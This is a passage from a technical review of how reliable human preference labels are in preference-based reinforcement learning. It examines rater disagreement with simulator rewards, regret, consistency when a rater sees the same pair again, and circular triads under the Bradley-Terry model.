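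Even these labellers could disagree with the simulator's ranking without making a mistake. For the four-legged walking robot, the instructions were to compare speeds once both robots were standing. The simulator's reward is instead a score for uprightness multiplied by a score for speed, as Cao and colleagues describe for the same task. If one robot stands a little straighter and the other walks a little faster, a labeller who follows the instructions may choose the clip with the lower reward.

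*CLARIFY* (2025) describes a similar human test that measured both how many pairs were clear enough to judge and how accurate the answers were. It also found that small gaps make pairs ambiguous. This fits the earlier evidence from the simulated walker, where most disagreements between raters involved a tie.

Close pairs matter more in practice than their share of all possible pairs would suggest, because training systems often select for them. Many systems, like the one from 2017, choose the pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differ most. Mu and colleagues prove, with an approximation, that this method favours pairs with small reward gaps. The logistic curve is steepest at a gap of zero, so the same error in a reward estimate changes the predicted preference most there. If two models estimate the gap at −1 and +1, they give the first clip a 27% and a 73% chance of winning.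 If they estimate it at 3 and 5, the chances are 95% and 99%. The proof assumes that the reward estimates are equally uncertain for every clip. In practice, the estimates may differ most for unfamiliar behaviour, which would weaken the effect.

Mu and colleagues tested how large the effect could be with a scripted rater that answered at random whenever the total rewards of the two underlying runs differed by less than 30% of the recent average. When they chose pairs by disagreement, this rater could distinguish only 24% to 36% of them, depending on the task. Their own method, which also favours pairs drawn from visibly different behaviours, raised the range to between 29% and 48%. They assumed the 30% threshold rather than measuring it in people. But when people labelled pairs chosen by each method, their answers also matched the simulator more often on the pairs from the new method. The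 rate of mismatches therefore depends partly on how the pairs are chosen.

### When the lower reward looks better

All these tests count an answer as wrong if it disagrees with the simulator's reward. That makes sense if the raters are trying to judge by that reward and fail, but "error" is misleading if they saw the difference between the clips and had a reason to prefer the one with the lower reward.

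Knox and colleagues looked for such a reason in their delivery task. Before judging any clips, people learned the rewards as amounts of money and practised driving the vehicle. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Coins earned $1 and roadblocks cost $1. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs, with "same" and "can't tell" among the possible answers. Since the team had also screened people for comprehension, ignorance of the rewards probably doesn't explain most of the judgements that departed from them.

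The score that predicted people's choices better than summed reward, the shortfall from the best possible play, is called regret. When the outcome of each move is certain, as it was in this task, it is

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

where V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given position. Unlike summed reward, regret counts how good the agent's position was at the start and how good it is at the end.

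For example, suppose a vehicle is five moves from its goal and loses 1 point per move. In the first clip it makes two moves toward the goal, and in the second it makes two moves away. The summed reward is −2 in both, so the usual formula predicts a 50–50 split. V is −5 at the start of both clips. The first clip ends with V at −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends with V at −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If raters follow the same logistic formula but judge by regret, 98% of them will choose the first clip. On a plot against summed reward, this pair would appear at a gap of zero even though almost all raters agreed.

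The team tested whether start and end positions affect preferences separately from the reward collected. They looked at pairs in which the first clip earned exactly 1 point less than the second, then at pairs with a difference of 2 points. Within each group, the usual formula predicts the same split of preferences for every pair. People still tended to prefer the clip that improved the vehicle's position more (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). The correlation is moderate, but it is hard to explain as random error, because random errors would not correlate with the vehicle's position.

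Regret still leaves a lot unexplained. Its reported loss of 0.573 means that the formula assigned a typical probability of only about 56% to the answers people chose, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for coin flips. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because the loss on a "same" answer can't go below 0.693. The rest could come from noise or from raters using a standard other than summed reward or regret. Knox and colleagues deliberately built a task in which people could easily recognise bad moves but would struggle to find the best ones, so some raters probably misjudged the value of a position even when they tried to consider it.

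This result has changed how some researchers simulate raters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories by summed reward and avoids short clips, because scripted labels for them don't match human judgements. Whole trajectories are safer because the regret and summed-reward formulas make identical predictions when two runs start in the same place, always finish the task one way or another, and involve no chance. Under those conditions, the two starting positions have equal value, and so do the two final positions, so the difference in regret is the same size as the difference in summed reward.

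Cao and colleagues had five volunteers compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's total reward above it, as a reference for pairs that were difficult to judge. The paper reports that most volunteers preferred the lower-reward clip when the higher-reward one looked clumsy or indirect, and illustrates one such comparison. The simulator's reward for this task depends on the distance from the gripper to the handle and from the handle to its open position, so it doesn't directly measure how graceful the movement is.

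The rewards were printed on the screen, so a failure to see which clip scored higher can't explain that preference. The case shows that people will sometimes knowingly choose the lower reward, but not how often, because Cao and colleagues offer it as an illustration and give no count of such pairs or of the volunteers' choices. Displaying the numbers probably also led some volunteers to choose the clip with the higher simulator reward, so volunteers who couldn't see them might have chosen the lower one more often.

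### What raters think the agent can do

The regret formula makes its own assumption, that the rater imagines perfect play after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better only for a driver who never slips. Two raters with the same values can therefore disagree about the clips because they have different beliefs about how reliably the car drives.

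To see whether such beliefs affect real answers, the team showed people videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey the traffic rules and overtake safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, the car was faster in one clip but left less room for mistakes, and was slower and safer in the other.

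People who had seen the crash leaned more toward the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues describe as small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Without ties, that would be about 65% against 35%.

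This result calls for caution, partly because only 146 of 259 participants passed the attention checks, and the team then balanced the groups at 46 people each. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence, so it doesn't cover pairs people were unsure about. The group with no introductory video did not differ significantly from either of the others, so it is unclear what raters believe when they haven't been shown anything. People who watched a crash may also have concluded that the researchers wanted them to reward caution, without changing their view of the car. Either way, a single video shifted the answers, and a formula based only on the two clips would treat that shift as noise.

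Dandekar and colleagues also argue that raters *should* take the agent's limits into account, which makes it harder to say what an error is. They trained agents in a simulation on a small grid with a cliff, using labels from artificial raters with different beliefs. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels that allowed for this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels that assumed perfect play. An answer that is wrong for a perfect agent can evidently be more useful for an imperfect one. When only 10% of moves were random, however, the labels that assumed perfect play did best.

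### Fifty people against a script

Most papers in this field test their methods with scripted raters, so it matters how closely their labels match people's. To test this, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected an unusually large number of human labels in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds of feedback, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips per task. Each person could choose either clip, call them equal, or answer "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. The scripted rater chose the clip with the higher summed reward.

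| | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority matches the script, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Return after first round, human / scripted labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Average return before last round, human / scripted labels | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average return after last round, human / scripted labels | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

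*A return of 1 equals the performance of a walker trained directly on the simulator's reward.*

Individual slips can't explain much of the mismatch in the top row, because each label is the majority of 50 judgements. Even if each rater has only a 70% chance of picking the better of two clips, the majority will pick it more than 99% of the time, provided the raters choose independently. Ties explain some of the mismatch. People often called the clips equal but the script never did, so every majority for "equal" counted as a mismatch. But the share of ties was similar for all three tasks, so ties don't explain why the labels matched the script so much less often for running than for walking.

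The clips don't explain it either, since the first round used the same 200 pairs for every task, but the rewards may. In the simulator's settings, the target speed is 1 metre per second for walking and 8 for running. Below walking pace, a difference in speed therefore changes the walking reward eight times as much as the running reward. An untrained walker barely moves, so its clips are probably much closer together in running reward, and small differences in posture could determine which clip the script picks. A person asked about running may reasonably be looking at something else.

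Agreement between the raters was very low in the first round, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of about 0.1. The three people who judged walker clips in the AlignDiff study agreed far more often, but they answered specific questions about features such as speed. Here 50 people had to say which of two nearly random movements was the better example of standing, walking or running. By the last round, kappa had risen to 0.45.

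That rise complicates Metcalf and colleagues' explanation for the bottom row of the table. They suggest that people become less able to guide the walker once its behaviour is close to the target, because good clips are hard to tell apart. If so, we would expect raters to disagree more or to call more ties. Ties did become more common for walking and running in the later rounds, but for standing they kept falling, and raters increasingly agreed on which clip was better. Yet standing had the lowest match with the script over the course of training and ended with by far the largest shortfall in return.

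This pattern would arise if raters shared a standard that differs from the simulator's, but not if they perceived the clips poorly. The simulator's reward for standing depends on the height and uprightness of the torso. People might also want the walker to keep still, although they were not asked what they were looking for. The reward model may also have generalised badly from the human labels for some other reason. The shortfall is measured in the simulator's reward, so a walker that stood exactly as people wanted could still score below 1.

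Human labels produced better walkers after the first round on all three tasks, even where they agreed least with the script's labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the ties, since the script picks a winner however small the gap. They also found that training on only the 100 pairs with the most agreement between raters did clearly worse than training on a random selection for standing and walking, and about as well for running. They conclude that scripted labels are a reasonable substitute for human labels when researchers compare methods, up to the final round of feedback.

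Scripted labels remain common. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses them for all its main experiments and suggests that crowd labels may be harder to fit because they mix several patterns of preference. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) gives each simulated user a separate reward and distorts the answers in five ways: shortsighted weighting of the steps in a clip, random choice, mistakes, skipped pairs and ties.

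### Which departures are noise?

A rater's answer can differ from the scripted reward's ranking for at least three reasons. The rater may slip, for example by pressing the wrong key. The difference between the clips may be too small to see. Or the rater may see the difference but judge the clips by another standard, such as where each clip ends, how graceful the movement is, or what the agent is likely to do next.

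| Reason | Where it appears | If the rater judges the pair again | If many people judge the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | At any gap | The answer is usually corrected | The majority picks the higher reward |
| Limit of perception | On close pairs | The answer may go either way | The majority is close to even, or slowly favours the higher reward |
| Different standard | Wherever the standards conflict | The answer stays the same | The majority may firmly pick the lower reward |

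Slips and limits of perception are noise because they make answers vary around what the rater would say with full attention and a clear view, and this variation averages out over enough answers. A few slips in 100 answers about an obvious pair won't change the ranking. But if all 100 people prefer a graceful movement to a clumsy one with a higher reward, another 100 answers will only raise the probability that the reward model assigns to people preferring the graceful one. In a real task with no scripted reward, that preference is the information researchers wanted from the raters.

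Perceptual errors are sometimes systematic. If the camera angle makes a hop look like a step, everyone may misjudge the pair in the same direction, and collecting more answers from that angle won't correct the error. The raters would change their minds if they saw the robot from the side, but in the data their error resembles the use of a different standard.

The evidence doesn't show how many mismatches come from each of the three reasons. When AlignDiff's workers compared speed or height and named a winner, they matched the simulator about 97% to 98% of the time, so slips and misperceptions can be rare when the question specifies the standard. The match was much lower in the walking and running tasks, but those tasks used different clips and treated ties differently, as well as asking broader questions. A single mistake rate, such as the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed on Atari,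 can't separate the reasons either. Researchers would learn more by showing the same person the same pair twice, because a slip should usually disappear the second time, while a considered preference should remain.

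## How often does a rater repeat the same choice?

Researchers can tell whether a rater has a firm view or is guessing by showing them the same pair twice, but not by asking a second person. Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated pairs on which a rater gives the same answer both times.

The main problem with repeating pairs is that raters may recognise a pair and give the answer they remember. Suppose a rater would repeat 68% of their choices if they judged every pair afresh. If they remember and copy a quarter of their earlier answers, the observed figure rises to 76% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68). A longer delay reduces this effect, but it also gives raters more time to change their minds, which looks the same in the data as answering at random.

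The position of the clips also affects the repeat rate. A rater who always picks the left clip will repeat every choice if the clips stay where they were and none if they swap sides.

A high consistency score doesn't show that raters are answering the intended question. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about human feedback on language models, gives the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person can be very consistent while judging something other than what the researchers intended.

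### Four people and a moving robot

*A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest comparison between raters' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other. Raters watched four-second simulations of a robot moving through a room with people in it. They gave its behaviour in the last second two scores from 0 to 100, one for not disturbing anyone and one for moving efficiently toward its goal without disturbing anyone. Four raters each scored 200 of the clips twice, and each pair of these raters scored at least 609 of the same clips.

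| Average weighted kappa | No disturbance | Efficient, no disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, two scores | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Raters 1, 2 and 3 with each other | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Rater 4 with the others | 0.60 | 0.61 |

*Averages of the published figures. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.*

Rater 4's self-agreement was 0.81 on disturbance and 0.73 on the combined question, close to everyone else's. This rater's low agreement with the others therefore evidently reflects a different but stable standard rather than carelessness.

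On the combined question, average agreement between raters fell by only 0.04, from 0.70 to 0.66, while average self-agreement fell by nearly three times as much. The combined question therefore seems mainly to have made each person less consistent, perhaps because they had to weigh efficiency against disturbance afresh each time. Bachiller and colleagues instead suggest that people may differ about how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently. The first explanation is tentative because there were only four raters, and kappas for scores don't translate directly into rates of repeated choices.

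### Ten repeated pairs in a robot-arm task

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) measured repeated choices between whole trajectories. Their 42 participants compared videos of a robot arm moving a can from one table to a bin on another. Half used a plain interface modelled on the one from 2017. The other half used FARPLS, which the team designed after raters said in interviews that they missed details and struggled to settle on criteria. It adds buttons that jump to key moments, such as collisions, and charts that show how unusual a feature of the movement is compared with other runs.

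Each person judged 105 different pairs. After the first 15, and then after every 10, the system inserted one pair that the person had already judged. This produced ten repeats per person.

| | Plain interface (21 people) | FARPLS (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices repeated | 79% (SD 15 points) | 89% (SD 16 points) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |

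The difference in consistency was statistically significant (p = 0.0046). The plain interface's 79% is the most relevant figure here for ordinary preference collection, because the task, screen and question all stayed the same.

Memory probably made raters repeat their choices more often. The system picked each repeat at random from the pairs already judged, so on average it came about 30 pairs, or six minutes of labelling, after the original. The pairs also used only 30 trajectories, so each person saw each trajectory about seven times and may have remembered which ones they liked. On the other hand, the scoring allowed ties, so some of the 21% may have been changes between a winner and a tie rather than complete reversals.

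The added trajectory information may not explain the whole improvement to 89%. FARPLS also displayed praise when people repeated a choice and suggestions to rest when they didn't. It chose pairs in a different order, starting with varied ones and accounting for how much previous raters had disagreed. Each person judged only 105 of the 435 possible pairs, so the FARPLS group may have had easier pairs. That group also spent 39% longer on the task, so some of the improvement could have come from looking more carefully.

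Average confidence did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.20). Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people using the plain interface were overconfident, since they were less consistent but about as sure of themselves. The evidence is weak. Confidence was 0.48 points higher in the more consistent group, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.3. Each person also gave only one overall rating, at the end, so we can't tell whether people felt surer about the choices they went on to repeat.

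Ten repeats are also too few to judge an individual. Someone who repeats 80% of choices in the long run has about a one in eight chance of repeating six or fewer out of ten. If everyone in the plain group had been equally reliable, chance would have produced a spread of about 13 points in their scores, close to the observed 15. In the FARPLS group, chance would have produced a spread of only 10 points, so the observed 16 suggests that some people really were less consistent than others.

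### The same 25 pairs in three interfaces

de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, showed 31 people pairs of routes taken by a simulated robot past a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in a virtual-reality headset, in videos from above and in first-person videos. The team randomised the order of the interfaces and of the pairs, and participants could not replay a pair or call a tie.

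| Interfaces compared | Same choice in both | SD across people |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality and view from above | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| View from above and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

de Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change between interfaces and that researchers should keep the interface constant. The advice is sensible, but the study has no same-interface baseline, because nobody judged a pair twice in the same one. If people would have repeated 90% of their choices within a single interface, then switching accounts for most of the changes. If they would have repeated only 70%, it may account for almost none.

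The 79% from the robot-arm task suggests that ordinary inconsistency was a large part of it. These pairs may well have been harder to judge, because participants were usually choosing between two acceptable routes. The team generated the routes with *EnQuery* (2024), which trains several versions of a navigation program to take different routes between the same start and goal, and then removed those that crossed themselves or ended in a collision.

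The interface probably still had some effect. When people changed their choice, they tended to prefer shorter, more direct routes on video, while in virtual reality they tended to prefer routes that left more room around the person. Random changes would not favour one kind of route on average. However, the team chose not to test these differences for significance because they had not controlled how the two routes in each pair differed.

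Participants also reported more confidence in their judgements in virtual reality than in either kind of video. No comparisons were repeated in virtual reality, so we can't tell whether participants were more consistent there.

### Repeat checks in driving and walking

Studies of driving and assisted walking sometimes repeat a condition, but usually not to measure how often people repeat a choice. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants experienced each driving condition twice and turned a knob to show how much risk they felt, from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the two risk curves by eye and with dynamic time warping, which stretches one curve in time to line it up with another. This can show whether someone felt risk at similar moments, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to choose the same drive again.

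People who test exoskeletons, which are motorised frames that help people walk, judge a movement by feeling it instead of watching it. The six users in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) could try a gait several times before stating a preference. After 30 trials, a validation phase began, but the users weren't told. Participants in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) made 12 comparisons, rested, and did another round to confirm which assistance they preferred.

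Validation of this kind tests whether people still like the setting that the method picked for them. They could reliably like that setting even if they often changed their answers about others, particularly similar ones. *ROIAL* (2020), another exoskeleton study, reports a lot of noise in users' ratings of individual gaits and proposes a separate study to measure it. The paper suggests causes including prior experience and the order in which people try the gaits.

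### Three days later

Repeat data on agent behaviour are limited, so studies of text provide a useful comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of language-model answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

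| First answer | Same answer preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers chose pairs of answers that differed substantially, so near-identical answers are unlikely to explain the low figure. The three-day delay makes memory a smaller problem than in the robot-arm task, but some people may have changed their minds in that time.

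Strong preferences appear more stable, as we would expect if people say "slightly better" when a pair is close. But the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" pairs to train and test their reward model.

Text judgements can be more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two language-model responses on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same responses in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. This is a loose standard, which random scoring would meet 52% of the time. Agreement between raters was much weaker. On similarity of meaning, Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was only 0.33. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but together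 they suggest that each rater applied a fairly stable standard and that these standards differed between raters.

### What does 68% imply?

When only two answers are possible, a rater who gives their more common answer with probability p repeats a choice with probability r = p² + (1 − p)², the same formula as for two raters. Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

With r = 0.68, √(2r − 1) = √0.36 = 0.6, so p = 0.8. If every pair were equally hard, raters would give their usual answer four times in five. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4.

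The estimate is rough. A 95% confidence interval around 51 out of 75 runs from about 57% to 78%, which puts p between 0.68 and 0.87, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the answers came from ten people. Raters could also answer "about the same". If a change from a winner to a tie counted as a failure to repeat, the formula underestimates p. For example, if 8 of the 24 changed answers were changes to a tie, raters named a winner both times in 67 cases and repeated their choice in 51 of them, or 76%, which gives p = 0.86.

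Pairs are not equally hard, and very different mixtures of easy and hard pairs produce the same average:

| Mixture of pairs | Average chance of the usual answer | Repeat agreement | Same answer in all of ten showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with p = 0.8 | 80% | 68% | 11% |
| 40% with p = 0.95, 60% with p = 0.62 | 75% | 68% | 24% |
| 36% always the same, 64% coin flips | 68% | 68% | 36% |

*By arithmetic, assuming two possible answers and no memory of earlier ones.*

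In the first row, the rater leans clearly one way on every pair but is never certain. In the last row, the rater is certain about roughly a third of the pairs and has no preference on the rest. For any mix of easy and hard pairs, the rater's average chance of giving their usual answer lies between r (here 68%) and the value for equally hard pairs (here 80%).

Showing each pair a third time would not distinguish the mixtures, because the chance of three identical answers is 1 − 1.5(1 − r), which is 52% for every row. Ten showings would separate them easily, but raters would start to remember their answers. It is more practical to sort the repeated pairs by some sign of difficulty, such as how strongly raters stated their preference. In the three-day study, this gives p = 0.85 for "much better" and 0.71 for "slightly better", though each group probably still contains a mixture.

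*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) provides direct evidence for such mixtures in moral judgements. It repeatedly asked people about the same scenarios, some meant to be controversial and others not. In the first of its two studies, answers to the uncontroversial scenarios were significantly more stable (p < 0.01). In the second, most people gave the same answer more than 90% of the time across both kinds, but on the controversial scenarios individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. So one person can be guessing about a question on which another has a settled view. Ratings of robot clips may differ, but a single average would hide the same kind of variation.

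A mixture of repeat rates is compatible with Bradley-Terry, because pairs with different reward gaps should have different repeat rates. Repeat agreement of 68% is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the model.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Some researchers use repeats to decide whose answers to keep. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, asked people to score videos of robots moving around other people and showed five control questions twice. Of the 34 people who answered all the control questions, 8 agreed very little with their own earlier answers (weighted kappa below 0.1). The team discarded their scores and those of people who were too far from the group average, and kept 22 raters.

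Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues warn that with so few repeats, a small change in a rater's answers can greatly alter their measured consistency. They therefore set a low threshold for self-agreement and relied partly on agreement with the group. A strict enough threshold for group agreement would have excluded rater 4 from the earlier navigation study.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) treats differences between people as preferences to preserve. Ten participants chose which actions a robot should take in 1,800 everyday scenes, and judged 20 of the scenes twice. The researchers then gave more weight to participants whose selections changed less. Their measure counts an action as a match if the person left it unselected both times, which can make people look more consistent than they are. If someone picks one action out of ten and later picks a different one, eight of the ten decisions are unchanged,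 so the score is 80% even though no action was picked both times.

In two datasets where people rated text from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. They found this in 20% of the candidate pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. These are not test-retest rates, because many of the prompts differed in wording or meaning. The team also examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange different ratings. One person scored a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. The team selected these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the cases show how much a person's ratings can vary, but not how often this happens.

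In the dataset about harmful prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency therefore can't be treated as symmetric noise that averages out.

Part of this pattern may come from the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter may favour severe raters even if they are no more careful. Choices between two clips have no such upper end, but filtering raters by consistency is fair there only if everyone repeats the same pairs. Otherwise, a rater who happens to receive mostly close pairs will change more answers than an equally attentive rater who receives obvious ones.

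## How often are judgements intransitive?

Researchers can check a rater's consistency by repeating a pair or by looking for circular triads, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce all three answers. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a paper about rankings by language models, points out that the triad check needs no outside standard of which item is better. It therefore works even for qualities such as humanness, which a simulator can't measure.

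If a rater compares A, B and C in pairs and can't declare a tie, the three answers can come out in eight ways. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. Someone who answers at random therefore produces a cycle in 25% of triples on average.

Kendall and Babington Smith turned the number of cycles into a coefficient of consistence in 1940:

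ζ = 1 − c / c_max

Here c is the number of circular triads among n items, and c_max is the largest number possible, which is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. A coefficient of 1 means there are no circular triads, and 0 means there are as many as possible. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) sets out the theory.

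If a rater has judged every pair, we can find c from each clip's number of wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one clip beats both others, so a clip with w wins accounts for w(w − 1)/2 such triples. Suppose five clips have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. They account for 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of the ten triples, so the other two are cycles. Five clips can have at most five cycles, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

The coefficient ζ is hard to compare between studies with different numbers of clips. Random answers give an average ζ of 0.5 with five clips, 0.25 with ten and 0.14 with twenty. The share of circular triples is easier to interpret because random answers make a quarter of the triples circular on average in all three cases.

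### Cycles from noise alone

A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model also produces cycles. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 7 to 3 each time, and under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A beats C with odds of 49 to 9, or probability 0.845. The two cycles then have these probabilities:

A beats B beats C beats A: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 = 0.076

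The reverse: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845 = 0.076

A cycle therefore appears in about 15% of triples, even though a single ranking lies behind every answer.

The two directions of a cycle are equally likely whatever the scores. Let a, b and c be the scores of clips A, B and C. The odds that A beats B are exp(a − b), the odds that B beats C are exp(b − c), and the odds that C beats A are exp(c − a). The exponents add up to zero, so the product of the three odds is 1. That product is also the probability of the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, divided by the probability of the reverse cycle, so the two probabilities are equal.

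The cycle rate alone is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, because closely matched clips can produce any rate up to 25%. A reliable imbalance between the two directions of a cycle is much stronger evidence.

Psychologists also use two looser conditions, which concern the probability of each answer. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

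| How often A beats C | Conditions met | A beats B beats C beats A | Reverse cycle | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | Bradley-Terry, strong and weak | 7.6% | 7.6% | 0 |
| 70% | Strong and weak | 14.7% | 6.3% | 0.28 |
| 50% | Weak only | 24.5% | 4.5% | 0.56 |
| 30% | None | 34.3% | 2.7% | 0.85 |

*By arithmetic, with A beating B and B beating C 70% of the time each, and independent answers.*

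The last column uses a method from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026), developed for comparisons with numerical results. The method splits any pattern of preferences into a linear part, which a set of scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which it can't. We apply it to log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds. For three clips, the cyclic part is one third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop. Bradley-Terry requires that sum to be zero. In the second row, the log-odds are 0.85 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and −0.85 for C over A, so the sum is 0.85 and the cyclic part is 0.28.

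Singh and Davidov distinguish a cyclic part from intransitivity. In the second row, A is still preferred to both other clips, and B to C, so the preferences have a clear order, but scores can't reproduce how strong they are.

### Testing the direction

Random answers can also make one direction of cycle more common than the other. Suppose A is 3 units of reward above B, and B is 3 above C. The plain formula gives cycles in only 0.45% of triples, split evenly between the two directions. If 10% of answers are random, the rate rises to 5.1%, and in 84% of the cycles A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That direction requires one wrong answer, at a gap of 6, while the reverse requires two, at gaps of 3. Random answers raise the chance of the single mistake far more than the chance of the two mistakes together.

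An imbalance therefore counts against the plain formula but doesn't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. Repeating the comparison of A and C helps to separate the explanations. Lapses around a single ranking would still leave A winning most of the time, so they can't explain a majority for C. The exact balance also depends on the logistic curve. With Thurstone's normal curve, the 70% example gives 7.2% of triples one way and 7.7% the other, a difference far too small to detect in most studies.

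Researchers also have to define the direction of a loop before they look at the answers. If they show one triple many times, they can count the loops in each direction. To combine different triples, they need to label the items in each one consistently, for example as fastest, middle and slowest. At the probabilities in the second row of the table, they would need about 220 sets of three answers for an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance between the two directions.

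### No published rate for clips of agents

Nobody appears to have published a cycle rate for clips of robots, games or driving. Finding a cycle requires judgements on all three pairs in a triple, and most training systems choose pairs to teach a reward model rather than to complete triples.

Some methods save work by inferring the third answer from the other two. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions, which compare each new clip with either the previous one or the best so far. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, the program adds a label for A over C without asking. Comparing with the best so far yields an average of nearly two labelled pairs per human answer. The added labels can't reveal a cycle because they are always consistent with a ranking. In the 70% example, a rater asked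 directly would contradict the added label about 16% of the time.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also relies on transitivity and acknowledges that real preferences can violate it even when the labels contain no noise. *VGI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, removes pairs that would create cycles before it compares automated scores with human preferences. Removing these pairs gives a cleaner test of the scores, but the remaining data can't be used to measure intransitivity.

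Intransitive judgements could be counted in existing data. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) reports 40,560 answers from 65 raters about which of two simulated drives through the same traffic scene was more reasonable. The public dataset contains 576 drives in 92 scenes and 1,682 compared pairs, or about six drives and 18 pairs per scene. Six drives make only 15 pairs, so the raters probably compared all three pairs in most sets of three drives from the same scene. Each pair also has about 24 answers, enough to estimate how strongly the raters favoured one drive over the other.

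Many of those leanings were slight, with a majority of no more than 60% on 180 pairs. Chance could easily reverse some of these, so a good count of cycles would have to allow for sampling error. Helou and colleagues instead used Bradley-Terry to score each drive and labelled the higher-scoring drive as better. This reduces noise but also removes any cycles from the labels.

The robot-arm study by Lyu and colleagues could also be used to measure intransitivity, since each participant judged about a quarter of the possible pairs. If the pairs had been chosen at random, each person would have completed about 57 triples, or roughly 2,400 across all 42 participants. Those triples would be especially useful because one person judged all three pairs in each.

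*RoboArena* (2025) compares robot control programs in pairs at several institutions, without telling the raters which program is which. Researchers could count cycles between the programs, as they could between agents in the Minecraft comparisons, but those would not be cycles between clips, because the scene and task differ from one comparison to the next. Program A might beat B at folding cloth and lose to C at opening drawers.

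### Videos of people and searches for web pages

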